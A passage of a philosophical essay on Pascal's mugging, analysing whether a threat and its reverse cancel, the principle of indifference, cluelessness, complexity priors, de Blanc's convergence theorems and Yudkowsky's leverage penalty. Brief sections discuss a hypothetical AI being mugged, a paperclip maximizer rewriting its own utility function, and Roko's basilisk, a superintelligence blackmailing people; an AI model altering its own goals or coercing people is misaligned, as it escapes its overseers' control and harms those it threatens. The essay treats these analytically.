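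In a footnote, Hájek and Jackson summarize the many-muggers response and note that it is consistent with classical decision theory, but they don't evaluate it. They themselves sound less confident about the balance, writing that once someone gives credence to the possibility that paying will cause vast misery, the calculations become more complicated and "it is hard to see how they will turn out".

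One source of difficulty is that Hiller and Hasan appeal to a practically unlimited number of symmetrical possibilities. Pairing equal items proves that two finite lists have equal totals, but infinite lists can behave differently. Suppose that the remote harms from refusing contribute expected losses of 1, 10, 100 and so on without end, and that the remote harms from paying contribute the same amounts. Matching like with like gives

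(1 − 1) + (10 − 10) + (100 − 100) + ... = 0.

But the same entries can also go in this order:

1 + (10 − 1) + (100 − 10) + ...

The running total is now 1, then 10, then 100, and grows without limit, so paying looks infinitely better. Another commenter in the 2007 thread made this point with 3^^^3, 3^^^^3 and so on. The order makes no difference if the contributions shrink fast enough for each list to have a finite total. But they may not shrink fast enough if, as Yudkowsky argued, harms can grow faster than their probabilities fall.

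Hiller and Hasan could reply that matching like with like isn't arbitrary, because each story about what happens if Pascal pays has one natural partner, the same story with paying and refusing swapped. This seems reasonable, but it relies on a principle for comparing infinite lists that isn't part of the expected utility formula.

### What could make the two credences equal?

Pairing the possibilities also assumes that the two in each pair are equally probable. The stranger concedes that some possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", but he claims that Pascal has no reason to give one set a greater total expected value than the other. Concluding from this that the two are equal requires the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to think any more likely than another.

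But this principle can give the same event different probabilities, depending on how one divides up the possibilities. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nothing else is known about them. Applying the principle to lengths makes all lengths equally likely, so the probability that the next cube has sides of at most half a metre is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so applying the principle to areas gives 1/4. Applying it to volumes gives 1/8.

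The mugger's victim faces the same problem. If she divides the relevant possibilities into "he kills if I refuse" and "he kills if I pay", indifference makes a and b equal. But he might kill for paying because he despises people who give in, or because he wants to discourage the funding of extortion. If she treats these as separate cases, she has three equally likely possibilities, and b is twice a. She could just as well split the refusal case instead, into killing out of anger and killing to protect his reputation, which would make a twice b. With the figures in the table and a fixed at 10^-15, she has an expected gain of 100,000 dollars from refusing if b is twice a, and an expected gain of 50,000 dollars from paying if a is twice b.

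A more careful version of the principle avoids this. She can ask whether swapping "pay" and "refuse" throughout everything she knows would leave her evidence unchanged, instead of counting cases. This is why heads and tails deserve equal credences for a coin she has no reason to think biased. However finely she divides the ways of landing heads, the swap divides the ways of landing tails just as finely. McCabe's keyboard case seems to pass this test, since he knows nothing about simulated worlds that distinguishes typing QWERTYUIOP from not typing it.

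Several people in the 2007 thread tried to show that the threat and its opposite are equally probable by using Solomonoff induction, which favors hypotheses that a short program can describe. One commenter argued that the reversed hypothesis has the same complexity as the original and the same evidence in its favor, so the two cancel exactly. Another asked whether the two were exactly the same, given that they describe different scenarios, and what would happen if a machine calculated their probabilities with no bias toward making them equal.

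This method is unlikely to give the threat and its reverse exactly equal probabilities. Each additional bit in the shortest program halves the starting probability. If the program for a mugger who kills people when his victim pays is one bit longer than the program for one who kills them when she refuses, b is half of a, and paying is worth 50,000 dollars in the table. Program length also depends on the programming language (strictly, on the idealized computer that runs the program), and the method doesn't specify which to use. Which of the two programs is shorter may change with the language. A victim could make the probabilities exactly equal by choosing a language that treats paying and refusing alike, but then the equality would come from her own judgment that the cases are symmetrical rather than from the calculation.

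### Symmetric ignorance and conflicting reasons

Ethicists face the same problem with ordinary acts, because every act has consequences that nobody can foresee. Kagan (1998) observes in *Normative Ethics* that any act has a very small chance of leading to an unforeseen disaster, and a seemingly equal chance of leading to something wonderful. If there is no reason to expect either, he writes, the two chances cancel out when one is deciding how to act.

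James Lenman challenged this kind of reassurance in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Trivial acts can change which people are conceived, and those people have descendants, so most of an act's consequences lie far in the future and can't be foreseen. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Adolf Hitler will be among her descendants. Judging acts by their consequences would require knowing how such distant effects compare, and Lenman thought that nobody knows this. He was not persuaded that the principle of indifference could make up for the missing knowledge, because having no idea how two enormous totals compare is not a reason to think them equal.

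Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) by separating two kinds of ignorance. In cases of "simple cluelessness", the evidence is symmetrical. Leaving home a minute later might change the traffic and lead to the conception of a future tyrant, but leaving on time might do so just as easily. Greaves argues that a restricted principle of indifference is reasonable here, and that people can go on choosing by the consequences they foresee. She applies the principle only to matching pairs of this kind, so she doesn't need a general rule for dividing up the possibilities.

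"Complex cluelessness" arises when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives might increase the future population or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population might be good or bad. These considerations don't mirror one another, so they need not be equally strong. Someone who can't say which side is stronger may be unable to justify either a precise figure or the claim that the two sides are exactly equal.

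The difference affects what the victim should do. If her evidence is symmetrical, so that a equals b, she should refuse to pay even one cent, because paying would cost her money without changing the expected harm. But suppose her reasons conflict, and she can say only that a − b lies between −10^-17 and 10^-17. With a harm of 10^20 dollars, paying might avoid an expected loss of up to 1,000 dollars or add one of the same size. Raising the price from one dollar to 500 wouldn't tell her whether to pay, because paying would still be worthwhile under some of the credences in her range.

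A cautious victim might still refuse without believing that a equals b. Suppose she judges each act by its worst expected result, the rule Pascal followed when he considered only the extravagant threat and gave in to it. If her credence in the reversed threat has the same upper limit as her credence in the threat, the worst expected result of paying is five dollars worse than that of refusing, so she should keep her money. But the two upper limits now have to match as precisely as a and b did before. If the upper limit for the threat is higher by one part in 1,000, she should pay when the threatened harm is large enough.

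McCabe's keyboard is a case of simple cluelessness, and the random person in the stadium probably is too. The mugger's victim may be in a different position, because somebody has told her which choice will cause the deaths. But she can also think of reasons to expect the opposite. For example, a man who opens with an absurd story may enjoy punishing people who believe him. Hiller and Hasan's stranger still thinks the remote possibilities balance, but he admits that if their total values were unequal, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

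## Does making the threat tip the balance against refusing?

Suppose the victim gave equal credence to the threat and the reversed threat before the mugger spoke. Unlike McCabe at his keyboard, she has now heard somebody say which choice will cause the deaths. The main objection to cancellation is that if hearing this makes one threat even slightly more credible than the other, the two no longer cancel.

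### An AI that calculates both probabilities

A person can dismiss the mugger because she can compare the result of a calculation with her sense of what is reasonable. An artificial intelligence can do this only if its programmers have provided for it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that an AI is its code, rather than something that receives the code as a servant receives instructions.

This is why he doubted that an AI would find the threat and the reversed threat exactly equally probable. A person who already thinks the demand is absurd has a motive to call the two probabilities equal, but an AI that calculates each one separately does not, and its results would be very unlikely to match to every decimal place.

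One commenter doubted that such an AI would ever hand over the money, because it would have to examine every equally complex hypothesis before acting and would effectively never finish. This would make it harmless but useless. A working AI has to stop examining hypotheses at some point, and Yudkowsky accepted that no mind with limited resources can consider them all. He thought it reasonable for such a mind to consider the reversed threat, since his commenters had. But an AI that compared only the threat and its reverse would still act on any difference it found between them.

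*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Somebody claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. According to the paper, a credence of about 10^-12 in the threat would be enough to make the AI give in. But this figure leaves out the reversed threat. The paper adds that the AI might rewrite its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximized utility. This could protect the AI whatever its credences in the threat and the reversed threat, but it would work by changing what the AI wants, and the original calculation might still have been correct.

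### How much evidence would be enough?

In the earlier example, with a at 10^-15, a harm of 10^20 dollars and a demand for one dollar, the two credences had to agree to about one part in 100,000. In general, the largest excess of a over b that still allows her to refuse, as a fraction of a, is

c / (a × H).

If the harm rises to 10^30 dollars, this fraction falls to one part in 10^15.

The same figures determine how strong the mugger's testimony has to be. If a and b were equal before he spoke, their new ratio is the likelihood ratio of his words, which is how likely a speaker who would carry out the threat is to say them, divided by how likely a speaker who would do the reverse is to say them. A ratio above 1.00001 makes paying worthwhile. If 200,001 beings with the necessary powers all made this threat, and 100,001 of them meant it while 100,000 meant the reverse, the victim would be exactly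 at this threshold.

One participant in the 2007 thread thought it very implausible that the words "I will kill 3^^^^3 people unless X" are no evidence that the speaker will do so, but allowed that the evidence might be weak enough to remove much of the problem's force. Someone replied that no evidence could be that weak. This seems right for Yudkowsky's number, since the ratio would have to equal 1 to more decimal places than anyone could write down. For a harm of 10^20 dollars, the mugger's words could conceivably be so uninformative that their ratio lies between 1 and 1.00001, but it's hard to see how his victim could know this.

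She could also question the rule that makes so small a difference decisive. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected utility maximization with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Neither paying nor refusing dominates the other when the two are considered in isolation. Paying gives the victim a slightly better chance of avoiding the deaths, but only refusing gives her a chance of avoiding them and keeping her money.

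Tarsney shows that when the decision-maker is also uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, many gambles with higher expected utility come to dominate their alternatives. The rule can therefore reproduce most of the sensible advice of expected utility theory, but it doesn't require anyone to accept an option whose advantage depends on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs.

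As a rough calculation, suppose the victim's uncertainty about everything else is spread evenly over a range worth 10^12 dollars. Giving up one dollar for certain raises her chance of ending below a typical level in that range by about 10^-12. Refusing raises that chance by at most the difference in risk, however large the harm is. If that difference is 10^-17, paying doesn't dominate, and she may refuse even though a is greater than b. Refusing doesn't dominate either, so the rule would also let her pay, and a much wider spread of uncertainty could change the result. Still, the rule lets her refuse without relying on an exact balance.

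### Is the mugger's word worth anything?

When McCabe asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, someone answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. This is true of people in general, and a victim who knew nothing else about the mugger could rely on it.

But she also knows that the mugger claims to be something other than an ordinary person, as another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out. If he is telling the truth, observations about how people behave may not apply to him, and if he is lying, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit and deserves no trust. A defender of the original answer replied that he would still be a person in the sense of a thinking being. Among thinking beings in general, one should expect the connection between words and deeds to be weaker, but still above zero.

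Whether it is above zero depends on why speakers tell the truth. A street robber usually spares people who pay because he only wants the wallet. The mugger's critics in the thread suggested that a being with his powers might be making threats just to test people, so the victim couldn't predict his behavior from that of robbers. They also noted that he has an obvious incentive to lie, because even if he could kill vast numbers of people with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars, he could exaggerate his powers and ask for ten.

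The reply to this last point was that a motive for lying about his powers isn't a motive for killing people who pay. One participant saw "no blatantly obvious reason" to torture people only if the victim did hand over the money. This is a fair reply, because a lie about the size of the harm doesn't change whether paying or refusing causes it. But a being who wanted to punish people for paying would first have to get somebody to pay, and the natural way to do that is to demand money with a threat, in much the same words as a being who meant it. The demand can favor the stated threat only if such traps are rarer than sincere threats, or if the beings who set them are less likely to use these words.

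The same thread contains a more ordinary threat that rests on somebody's word. Two men each demand ten dollars. One has a crude homemade pistol, and the other is unarmed but claims that a friend who is a sniper is watching. The man with the pistol has never met the sniper, but the rumor keeps him from shooting the unarmed man. Another participant argued that anyone who refuses the unarmed man is at least slightly more likely to be shot by a sniper. That seems right, because snipers exist, some people have dangerous friends, and a robber's friends are more likely to shoot someone who refuses him than someone who pays. The victim of the mugger from outside the Matrix doesn't have similar knowledge of what motivates such muggers.

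A record of past behavior could supply some of this evidence. If the mugger had made small threats before, always carrying them out when people refused and never when they paid, she would have good evidence about how he would act if he had his powers, but still no evidence that he had them.

### Why would he need a wallet?

Hiller and Hasan argue that the demand is itself evidence against the powers. Their stranger remarks that a being with such vast abilities most likely wouldn't bother with a trifle like Pascal's wallet. In a footnote they set this out with Bayes' theorem. Let S be the claim that the mugger has superpowers and M the fact that he is trying to mug Pascal. Then

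P(S given M) = P(M given S) × P(S) / [P(M given S) × P(S) + P(M given not-S) × P(not-S)].

P(S) is tiny to begin with. They add that P(M given S) is intuitively much lower than P(M given not-S), since a being who could create quadrillions of happy days has less use for ten livres than an ordinary swindler does. The attempted mugging should therefore lower Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers. They conclude that, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, the mugger's testimony should not make Pascal more confident that it is true.

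Suppose that one in 1,000 people without powers would make such a demand, but only one in 10,000 beings with powers would. Hearing the demand then divides the victim's credence in the powers by about 10. The fame of the story may lower that credence further. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* observed that people know about the mugging and know that others know about it, and anyone who has read the post can repeat the threat without having any powers.

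This argument concerns how the demand affects the victim's credence that the mugger has the power. Her decision also depends on how he would use it, and the demand has a separate likelihood ratio for each question. The power ratio is how likely the demand is from a being with the power, divided by how likely it is from someone without it. The direction ratio is how likely the demand is from a being who would carry out the stated threat, divided by how likely it is from one who would carry out the reverse. The power ratio can be well below 1 while the direction ratio is above 1.

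Suppose the victim starts with a credence of 10^-15 that the mugger can do the harm, which is 10^20 dollars. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that if he has the power, he will carry out either the threat or its reverse, and that she thinks these equally likely before he speaks. The power ratio is one tenth, as above, and the direction ratio is 3. Her credences then change as follows.

| | Before the demand | After the demand |
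|---|---|---|
| Credence that he has the power | 10^-15 | 10^-16 |
| Credence in the threat, a | 5 × 10^-16 | 7.5 × 10^-17 |
| Credence in the reversed threat, b | 5 × 10^-16 | 2.5 × 10^-17 |
| Difference in risk, a − b | 0 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| Expected loss that paying avoids | $0 | $5,000 |

The demand has cut her confidence that he is dangerous by a factor of ten, and her credence in the stated threat by more than four fifths. But her credence in the reversed threat has fallen further, so she has a reason to pay that she did not have before. Hiller and Hasan may be right that the demand is evidence that he lacks the powers, but this doesn't show that she should refuse.

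A low enough power ratio would show it, provided the harm isn't too large. If the direction ratio stays at 3, the difference in risk is half of her credence in the power. Paying one dollar stops being worthwhile once that credence falls below 2 × 10^-20, which is 50,000 times smaller than her starting credence. Perhaps beings with such powers are 50,000 times less likely than swindlers to ask strangers for a dollar. But at a harm of 10^30 dollars, they would have to be 500 trillion times less likely, and no intuition about what they want supports so large a figure.

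The point about the wallet also affects the direction ratio. If the mugger doesn't need the money, he must have some purpose other than robbery, and his victim doesn't know what it is. She then has much less reason to expect him to spare those who pay, so the ratio should move from 3 toward 1. Hiller and Hasan come close to saying this when their Pascal remarks that he seems just as likely to get his bliss whether or not he gives up his wallet. But if she assigns a credence of 10^-16 to his having the power and the harm is 10^20 dollars, she should keep her dollar only if the ratio is within about 2 parts in 10,000 of 1. Her ignorance of his motives gives her as much reason to distrust a ratio of 1.0001 as a ratio of 3.

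### What if she can't tell which way the difference goes?

A commenter named Andrew objected that the other participants were making up all the numbers while insisting that the expected gain from paying was positive. He argued that the victim might have the sign wrong, so that paying was the dangerous choice, not that two enormous quantities would cancel exactly. He compared the mugger with a man holding a bomb in a school. In that case, he would ask the police how best to calm the man down. The important question would be whether giving the man five dollars made him more or less likely to light the fuse, and it would be a mistake to assume in advance that it could only help.

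The police have dealt with other people who made threats, but nobody has experience with operators from outside the Matrix. One response is to remain agnostic. *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?* (XiXiDu, 2014), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists several remote possibilities, including that each utterance of "abracadabra" brings a wonderful future to 3^^^^3 simulations of humanity. In the comments, RowanE said that there was no evidence to favor this over the opposite hypothesis. Solipsist objected that the two would have to balance to an enormous number of decimal places. When RowanE asked what was wrong with being agnostic about which outweighed the other, solipsist answered that finding out would be hugely valuable.

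Decision theorists measure this value by comparing how well a person can expect to do with the information and without it. Suppose the victim is sure that a and b differ by 10^-17 but thinks either is equally likely to be the larger. If the harm is 10^20 dollars, paying the mugger either lowers her expected loss by 1,000 dollars or raises it by 1,000 dollars. These average out to zero, so she should keep her one dollar. If she could learn the sign of the difference, there is a 50% chance she would find that she should pay, which would leave her 999 dollars better off. The information is therefore worth 499.50 dollars, and she should be willing to pay an investigator up to that amount to find the sign by studying the mugger's motives, even though she should refuse to give the mugger one dollar.

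Few investigators could help her. The mugger's answers would be more testimony that she distrusts, and an inquiry with only a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the sign would be worth about 50 cents. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, however, an inquiry with almost any chance of success would be worth everything she owns. An agnostic who accepts this calculation may refuse to pay the mugger but spend her life researching muggers, which is hardly more sensible than paying.

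Her agnosticism also has to be very evenly balanced. She should pay the dollar he asked for if she thinks it more than 50.05% likely that the threat is the more probable of the two. At 50.1%, paying has an expected benefit of two dollars. An agnostic with precise credences therefore faces the original difficulty again, because she has to justify an almost exact balance between the two signs. If she declines to give a precise figure, she is in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, and the expected utility formula alone does not determine whether she should pay.

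### Threats that nobody has made

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, a participant named Mitchell wrote that people can do this to themselves without a mugger, by supposing that some act of theirs determines whether 3^^^^3 people live or die. He thought this just as possible as a visit from a messenger who says so. Someone replied that an imagined threat comes with no evidence in either direction, while a spoken one provides at least a little. Someone else doubted that the imagined threat was free of evidence, because whoever runs the simulation might have put the thought into the person's head.

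That last suggestion is ingenious, but it gives little guidance. An operator who implants the thought "typing this will kill people" could be sincerely warning someone or trying to stop them from typing something that would save people. There is no speaker whose motives or past conduct one could examine. Hiller and Hasan play with the idea when their mugger tells the reader that anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly the mugger, and should give that person a wallet. Their stranger answers that people who were really going to receive days of bliss this way most likely wouldn't hear about it from an imagined mugger in a philosophy journal.

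Some remote dangers without a threatener are asymmetrical, though. Another possibility on XiXiDu's list is that cooling something to near absolute zero might endanger humanity. RowanE thought that genetically modified crops and extreme cold, unlike "abracadabra", were more likely to go one way than the other if they had extreme outcomes at all. People can look for evidence of these dangers in the world. One commenter noted that physicists had already made smaller objects much colder than the one in question, so the supposed effect would also have to depend on size.

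*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before acting on a small probability of an enormous effect, one should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and should look for other hypotheses for which the product of the two is at least as large. The mugger's victim tends to skip this search because the mugger has already given her a hypothesis. The rival hypotheses need not cancel out the mugger's, because they may recommend a third course of action rather than the opposite one. But searching for them keeps her from deciding solely on the basis of the possibility that somebody happened to mention first.

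Roko's basilisk is the best-known example of a threat that nobody has actually made. In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko described a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. No such machine exists, so readers have only Roko's reasoning about what it might want. Other users proposed opposite threats, such as a superintelligence that aims to prevent the basilisk and might just as well punish the people who had helped create it. If a reader finds the two equally likely and their punishments equally bad, fear of punishment gives her no reason to help either. She might think them unequal, since a machine that owed its existence to such threats would have a motive for making them. Yudkowsky replied that once the machine existed it would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, and that people today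 don't know enough about such a future agent for the blackmail to work. Both replies make the original threat less credible, but readers can only guess whether they make it exactly as credible as the opposite threat.

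## Does a larger threatened harm make a threat less credible?

The threat and its opposite have to balance so closely only because the mugger can threaten any amount of harm. Suppose the victim's credence in the threat, a, falls at least as fast as the harm, H, grows, so that a × H never exceeds some fixed amount k. If b is her credence in the reversed threat, the difference in risk, a − b, can't be larger than a, so the expected loss that paying avoids can't exceed k. If k is worth less than five dollars, she should refuse, however likely the reversed threat is and however much harm the mugger threatens. But she needs a reason to lower her credence that fast.

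### Naming a number second

The philosopher Peter Baumann's reply to Bostrom's dialogue, *Counting on numbers* (2009), describes a game in which you name a number, then I name a number, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would agree to go first. In a second game, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because I win whenever m is larger than n. Bostrom's mugger plays it when he gets Pascal to give a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion and only then offers 1,000 quadrillion days.

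Baumann thinks Pascal's credence should depend on the size of the promise. Baumann points out that Pascal himself reasoned this way when he doubted that the mugger could produce 20,000 livres, and that the mugger didn't object. According to the Gwern.net essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann's only argument against a probability fixed in advance is that such a probability would be extremely implausible.

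The post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects his solution. Large sums of money are harder to come by than small ones, but the mugger claims to produce every reward by the same magic, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the mugger has the magic, not on how much he offers to do with it. A commenter replied that the content of the promise does matter. Suppose Pascal gives odds of 1 in 10^30 that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, and the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal should be about 80% confident that the mugger will do it.

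The card trick shows that Pascal's credence in a particular promise can be far higher than the 1 in 10 quadrillion he gave, but not that it can be lower. Someone who would keep every promise would keep the promise of 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal can't consistently think that keeping this one promise is less likely than keeping them all. Before he hears the offer, his credence in any promise must therefore be at least 1 in 10 quadrillion.

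He could still lower his credence after hearing the offer if the number itself were evidence of a swindle. For the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days to be merely fair, his credence would have to fall from 10^-16 to 10^-18. That would require swindlers to be 100 times more likely than genuine operators to name such a number, which is believable, since swindlers gain by exaggerating. For an offer of 10^24 days, they would have to be 100 million times more likely, and the required ratio grows in proportion to the offer. A being who can grant any finite reward has no obvious reason to avoid large numbers, so it's hard to see why the evidence should grow stronger without limit.

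### Short descriptions of vast numbers

A general method for assigning starting credences might make them fall fast enough as the threatened harm grows. But Solomonoff induction, the method Yudkowsky had in mind, penalizes a hypothesis for being complicated, not for involving many people. Each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves its starting probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

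*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) works out how much protection this gives. Its mugger offers to save lives instead of threatening them. Suppose he promises to save a googol (10^100) lives for five dollars. A penalty of 332 bits is enough to offset that number, because 2^-332 is about 10^-100. A full description of the mugger's universe, its physics and his mind probably needs more than 332 bits, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one.

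But if the mugger promises a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, offsetting that number takes a penalty of more than three googol bits, even though the number is easy to describe. If replacing "googol" with "googolplex" adds 50 bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about 10^15, while the number of lives grows by a factor of practically a googolplex.

Yudkowsky concluded that a mugger has to apply exponentiation at least twice to overcome the penalty. Bostrom's mugger offers only 10^18 days, and Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance that a random person runs our world as a simulation below 1 in 10^18. On this view, Pascal should have given a lower probability.

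The laws of probability don't require credence to shrink as fast as the threatened harm grows. The credences in all the rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, and there are so many enormous numbers that most must receive tiny credences, but the few with short descriptions need not. Someone could assign credences of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 to threats against 10, 10^10 and 10^(10^10) people, and continue in the same way. The credences add up to 1/2, but the expected number of deaths grows with every threat on the list.

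### When the sum has no total

A complete calculation of expected utility has to include every hypothesis, not just the mugger's. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this total may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. The agent has already tried a finite number of inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

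- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function, meaning every rule that a computer program could follow to produce an answer for each input, that fits the results so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for it.
- Utility depends on the output and has no limit on its size, and it is at least as large in size as some computable function that also grows without limit.

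Under these assumptions, no untried input has a defined expected utility. The proof starts with one such input and the first j programs in a list of all programs. Some of these programs never finish on that input, so the proof considers the largest output among those that do. This largest output exceeds every computable function of j for infinitely many values of j.

De Blanc converts the program with the largest output into a hypothesis that fits all the agent's data and whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as that output. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink as fast as these utilities grow. Probability times utility therefore has an absolute value of at least 1 infinitely often, and the sum doesn't converge. Bounded utilities always give a sum that converges, so an agent with a computable utility function avoids this problem exactly when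 the function is bounded.

The theorem doesn't imply that the victim should pay. If her situation meets its assumptions, neither paying nor refusing has an expected utility, and neither does an unrelated action such as typing QWERTYUIOP. The mugger therefore can't claim that paying has a higher expected utility than refusing.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. He calls the assumption about utility perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, because such an agent resembles a person who cares about perceiving his family rather than about his family. The mugger's victim cares about people she will never see, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to her, and whether her expected utility converges depends on the details of her values. De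 Blanc mentions fewer hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function as possible remedies, but he thinks the simplest may be to bound utility.

### Credences that fall with the promise

Hiller and Hasan's dialogue tests Baumann's idea with explicit formulas. Their Pascal declines to give a single credence for all promises. Instead, his credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss, if he promises that many, is

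1 / [10^6 × (x + 1,000)].

This probability is about one in a billion for a single day. Multiplying the probability for x days by x gives the expected number of days, which is always less than a millionth. The wallet is worth one day to Pascal, so he should keep it whatever number the mugger names.

The mugger responds by not naming one. Pascal now has to guess what the promise will be, and he assigns a probability of 1/2^x to a promise of x days. Adding up all the possibilities gives an expected gain of about two billionths of a day. (The dialogue gives one billionth, which makes no difference to the argument.)

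Then the mugger introduces his Boss. Whenever he would have promised x days, she has arranged for 2^x of his colleagues to promise Pascal the same number silently. This cancels the 1/2^x, and the expected gain becomes the sum, over every x from 1 upward, of

x / [10^6 × (x + 1,000)].

These terms rise toward one millionth. After about a million terms, their total exceeds one day, and it keeps growing without limit. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that the colleagues are serious. If the terms are divided by that number, the total takes about 10^24 terms to exceed one day, but it still grows without limit.

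Pascal can make his credence fall faster by replacing x with 2^x in his formula. His expected gain is then only about 5 × 10^-8 of a day, even if he takes the colleagues' existence for granted. But the Boss could defeat this formula too, by recruiting 4^x colleagues.

Hiller and Hasan conclude that Pascal has four options and no good reason to choose any of them. He can set a minimum credence for all promises, but then the mugger will promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. He can let his credence fall only as fast as the reward grows, but then the offer can be turned into something like the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins 2^n rubles if a coin lands heads n times before its first tails. Each possible number of heads adds the same amount to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. He can let his credence fall exponentially faster than the reward grows and revise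 the formula each time the mugger describes greater powers, but this looks like an excuse for keeping his wallet. Or he can refuse to give a formula, but then he has to explain why he gives probabilities for anything else. Hiller and Hasan instead answer the mugger with their many-muggers argument.

However, the colleagues defeat the first formula only because it depends on what each of them promises, while the total they offer is 2^x times larger. If Pascal's credence fell in proportion to the total, adding colleagues wouldn't help the mugger. But Pascal has no reason to tie his credence to the total, other than his wish to refuse.

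### How many people can decide the fate of N others?

In reply to *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why larger threats would be less credible. When a great many people get hurt, he proposed, the outcome is unlikely to depend on what any random person claims to be able to do. Suppose that in a world of T people, nobody's fate depends on more than one person's decision. Each person who controls the fates of N people uses up N of the T fates, so at most T/N people can have that much control. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 1 in N chance of being one of them.

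*Pascal's Muggle* uses a looser version in which up to ten people can share responsibility for an event and up to ten such events can settle someone's fate. The limit is then 100 in N, which makes little difference when N is a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty". It keeps the expected number of lives at stake roughly constant, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

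He could still gain by asking for less. At a credence of exactly 1 in N, paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. In a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim haggles, offering a penny for N/500 lives. Her credence is then 500 in N, so she again expects to save one life. The effect of smaller offers also undermines an argument in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. The essay claims that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the reward, because otherwise a mugger could change the victim's answer by splitting a demand for 20 dollars into 2,000 demands for a penny. But splitting can change her answer under a proportional rule too, because each small offer has the same expected benefit as the large one at a two-thousandth of the price. If that benefit is worth one dollar to her, she will accept every small offer and reject the large one.

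Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with Solomonoff's penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe, the expected number of lives falls from one to about 10^-100, and the victim can refuse to pay even a penny. The total over all hypotheses is also finite, because the leverage penalty offsets the number of lives and the complexity penalty makes the remaining terms shrink. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule this out, because probabilities that shrink as fast as the utilities grow have no lower limit that a program could calculate.

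The counting argument works less well for Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal is the only person affected, and it isn't unusual for a man to control his own fate. A defender of the argument could count days instead of people, and say that few days in a life of 10^18 days can decide how all the others go. This is a reasonable extension, but it requires Pascal to regard today as a random day from a life he doesn't yet know he will have.

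*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Trillions of future people might benefit from a solution to global warming, so we would have to start by giving humanity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of doing anything about it. *Pascal's Muggle* answers this well with a more extreme case. Suppose that the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth will determine whether about 10^80 centuries of life ever take place. The initial probability of being in such a position is around 10^-68, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that. If everything is as it appears, almost nobody outside Earth's early history has experiences like ours, so a look around the room is enough to convince us that we live in that period.

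### Evidence that could never be enough

Yudkowsky's main objection is that for much larger numbers, no evidence would be enough. In his story, a mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and the victim assigns this a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the street start screaming. She now accepts that he has extraordinary powers, but she remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people.

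Bayes' theorem implies that she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), to raise her odds to even. By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, nothing a human brain could take in over a century would have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26). Her credence is positive, as regularity requires, but in practice she is as closed-minded about this promise as someone whose credence is zero.

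The same objection arises without magic. Later in the story, the victim's colleague at a physics institute discovers simple equations that fit all the astronomical data on dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. Under the penalty, the victim has to reject the equations because they would give people alive today too much influence. This is a serious objection to the penalty as a rule for belief, since how useful a theory would be to our descendants seems to have no bearing on whether it is true.

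Yudkowsky's partial reply is that the victim doesn't have to believe the mugger in order to pay him. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, her credence rises from 1 in N to a billion in N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. She should then hand over the five dollars, even if the mugger names a larger number. Her decision now depends on the strength of his evidence, which seems right, and a mugger who offers only his word gets nothing. But the problem with belief remains, because she still thinks it practically certain that her five dollars will do no good, and the physicist still can't believe her own equations.

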